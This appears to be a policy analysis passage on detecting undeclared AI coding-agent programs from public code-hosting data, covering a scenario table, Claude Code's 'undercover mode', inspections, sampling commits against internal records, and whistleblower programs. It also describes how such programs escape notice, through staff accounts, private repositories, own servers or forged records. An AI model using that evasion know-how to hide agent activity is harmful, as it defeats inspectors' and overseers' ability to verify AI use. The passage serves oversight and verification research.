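How much code-hosting data could reveal depends heavily on how an agent program works. In the first column of the table, agents contribute openly to public projects, but the organization doesn't admit to running them. In the second, employees submit the agents' work as their own.

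| | Tests agents openly on public projects | Submits through staff accounts | Works only in private repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public traces | Pull requests, replies to reviewers, activity times | Commits that resemble other employees' work | None, barring an accident |
| Difference from permitted use | Possibly an unusual pace, range of projects or style | Little or none | Outsiders have nothing to compare |
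| Link to the organization | Difficult from public data, easier with platform logs | Often easy, because profiles name the employer | Possible only with private records |
| Likeliest source of exposure | Maintainers, or a platform investigation | An employee or a leaked tool | An employee, an inspection or intelligence work |

An outsider has a real chance of noticing an undeclared agent program only if it tests its agents in public. When agents answer reviewers for weeks, maintainers have many opportunities to spot strange behavior, and accounts that contribute to dozens of projects leave enough work to compare. Outsiders could plausibly discover that somebody was running a large group of agents, but they would probably need the platform's records to find out who.

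An employee's profile may openly name the company, so an investigator can easily link the account to an organization. But the investigator can't see whether the employee, a permitted agent or a secret one wrote the code.

Anthropic built Claude Code's "undercover mode" so that its staff could make public contributions without a visible sign of the agent, which makes it a real parallel to an undeclared agent program. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may let Anthropic test advanced models, but doesn't establish that the company concealed a program from anyone entitled to know. People learned about the mode from leaked source code, not by recognizing commits made with it.

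If a program works only in private repositories, public code data can't reveal it unless somebody makes a mistake. GitHub could technically search the private repositories it hosts, but it would have to inspect the confidential code of many innocent customers, and the organization running the program could avoid the search by using its own server.

### Using a weak clue

A clue can be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as the next step takes little effort and does little harm. Scher makes this point about lie detectors, which are unreliable but might still give an investigator a reason to look further. Similarly, a suspicious group of accounts might justify asking the platform to check for shared tokens, but it would be far too weak as evidence to justify searching someone's home.

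A cautious investigator could begin with public evidence, such as whether the accounts answer when a maintainer asks who runs them. The platform could then compare its own records and report only whether the accounts appear connected. A formal inspection would come later, if at all. Scher suggests international warrants modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries the right to have inspectors visit any facility at short notice. No country has ever used that right, so even a strong suspicion might not lead to an inspection.

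Public commits could be more useful for checking organizations that have already agreed to monitoring. These organizations would have to explain their own commits, so inspectors wouldn't need to recognize an agent from its style. Scher proposes that such organizations keep records of code changes, meetings and computing work and show selected ones to inspectors. An inspector could choose 50 public commits by a company's employees and ask for the matching internal records. If the records showed that a permitted agent had written a commit, the inspector could compare its session log with the published code. If the records were missing or contradicted the public history, the inspector could investigate that specific discrepancy.

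An organization could forge the records or leave its secret work out of them, and sampling public commits would miss work that never became public. For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 percent of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee can explain which system wrote the code, who ran it and how much freedom it had, details that commits usually omit.
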